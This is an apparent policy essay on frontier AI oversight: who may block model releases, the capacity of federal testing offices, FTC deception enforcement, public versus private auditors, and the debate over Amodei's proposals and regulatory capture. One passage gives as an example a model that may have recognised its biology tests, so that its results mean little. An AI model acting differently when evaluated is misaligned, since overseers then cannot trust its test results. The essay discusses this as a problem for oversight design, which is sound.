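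Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would instead let the government block a model it considered unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in court. The partisan site Freedom Bunker relayed this from a Reuters report in *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

The order matters because so many findings about AI models are inconclusive. An auditor might report, for example, that a model may have recognised its biology tests, so its good results mean little. Under Anthropic's draft the model would probably still go on sale, since no judge could find an imminent risk on that evidence. Under the senators' approach the government might hold it back until someone ran a better test. Aviation works like the senators' approach, because an aircraft without a certificate can't carry passengers. In June Amodei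 himself compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wrote that their release should be blocked or reversed if they don't meet "high standards of safety" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*), which is stricter than his company's draft.

A government can also be required to test models without having the power to act on the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which CAISI, the federal testing office, must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot block any release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. The strength of the law then depends on the staffing of one small office. If CAISI could evaluate 24 models a year and developers released 30, six would be released unexamined, and a developer could time its release for a busy month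 to avoid evaluation.

The American government has already stopped releases with hardly any rules in place. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. That month, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Companies can't prepare for a standard that doesn't exist, and auditors can't check against one. Without criteria, officials can also favour companies they like. Any law that gives officials the power to block releases should therefore include the criteria, a deadline for giving reasons and a quick appeal.

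### Enforcing promises that nobody had to make

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken promise as deception, even a voluntary one such as the White House Accord. It would have to show that the company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, which is easier when the promise was specific.

For a first offence, the FTC can usually get an order but not a fine. The order can still be far-reaching. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and the order required it to hire an outside assessor for 20 years. The assessor, PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users, which was exactly the kind of failure the controls were meant to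 prevent.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the order and rewrote its terms. The FTC now approves the assessor and can remove it. The assessor has to do its own sampling and testing and may not rely mainly on what managers tell it. The settlement gave a regulator both of the powers that private audit lacks without a new law, but it took seven years and a scandal to reach and applied to only one company.

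States have their own deception laws. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. Whatever the outcome, a state that sues can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which none of the evaluators working at OpenAI can do. If documents disclosed in court contradict what an evaluator was told, they would also help in judging the terms of its access.

Anthropic is now listed on Nasdaq, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. This gives it a further reason to be careful, because the Securities and Exchange Commission and shareholders can take legal action against a listed company that misleads investors about something important.

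Deception law can't be used against a developer that promised nothing, so the developers most exposed to it are those that made specific commitments. Only a duty that applies to every developer, like the one in Illinois, avoids this problem.

### Public evaluators or private ones?

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need developers' fees, and its staff can work with classified information about weapons. But British law doesn't require developers to give it access, so it tests models by agreement. It also can't block a release.

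Merlin Stein and co-authors studied auditing in nine industries in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They found that the best division of labour between public and private bodies varied with the risk, the sensitivity of the information and how hard the claims were to verify. Frontier AI rates high on all three, so they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, particularly those that need inside access. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security, which resembles work they already do elsewhere, and run tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

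They also think that a public auditor in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff, as regulators of nuclear power and medicines do. Comparisons with other industries can't determine the number, but the estimate is right about the scale. A public body with the authority but not the staff ends up like the plan the Institute for Security and Technology criticises.

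That institute nonetheless sees an advantage in government assessment. There are only about five frontier developers, so building a public team could be quicker than building a market of private assessors, and the team would be more independent. Brundage and colleagues would rather not depend entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. Political risk is another reason to avoid depending entirely on governments, given what happened to the PCAOB when its members and budget changed.

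These positions can be reconciled by dividing the work. For the biological-weapons claim, government scientists could test the model without its safeguards, since they are allowed to see classified information about what to look for, while a private auditor checks that the filters run on every platform. Private auditing would continue if an administration lost interest, and the government team would notice if the auditor became too lenient. The main difficulty is paying for hundreds of government specialists who could earn far more at the companies they examine.

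### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei set out principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main proposals:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
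- Evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees.
- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He added that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Some critics say this doesn't go far enough, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi likes most of the principles but doubts that the tests and audits would be effective, because companies could game the risk reports if they wanted to.

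Sacks, by contrast, argued on the same day that the bill Anthropic has been promoting in Congress would cover too many models. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. According to OhmyNews, he also thinks a start-up that adapts someone else's open model of that size would presumably "inherit the full weight of the regime". He calls this regulatory capture, meaning that a big company shapes a law to burden its smaller rivals.

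The economics behind the complaint are sound. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that audits are a fixed cost. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion. Anthropic has also warned, in *Third-party testing*, that badly scoped tests could increase the chance of regulatory capture.

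But this is an argument about which companies the bill should cover. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Jack Clark of Anthropic had made a similar point in reply to an earlier accusation from Sacks, saying that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups can help everyone, as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

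Illinois requires audits only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing. Under European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An American bill could copy both rules in a few lines, and if Anthropic resisted them, Sacks's accusation would look much stronger.

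Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would be a worse fix. If Ball is right that a given capability gets about ten times cheaper in a year, a danger that first appears in a model of that size could soon appear in much smaller models that the law wouldn't cover. A revenue test would also leave a gap, since a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very dangerous model. A regulator could close both gaps if it had the power to designate particular developers and a duty to publish its reasons.

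Sacks says METR is too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to police other companies, a complaint that is harder to address through the wording of a law. If Congress makes audits mandatory while only a few groups can do them, Anthropic's rivals may have to let in the evaluators who know Anthropic best. The law could let a developer object to a particular evaluator and have the regulator choose the replacement.

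Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, plans to push for independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Trump could veto a bill for such testing, but the Illinois audits don't depend on him unless Congress overrides state law. The Illinois law lacks a way to keep bad auditors from doing these audits, and the state has until 2028 to add one.
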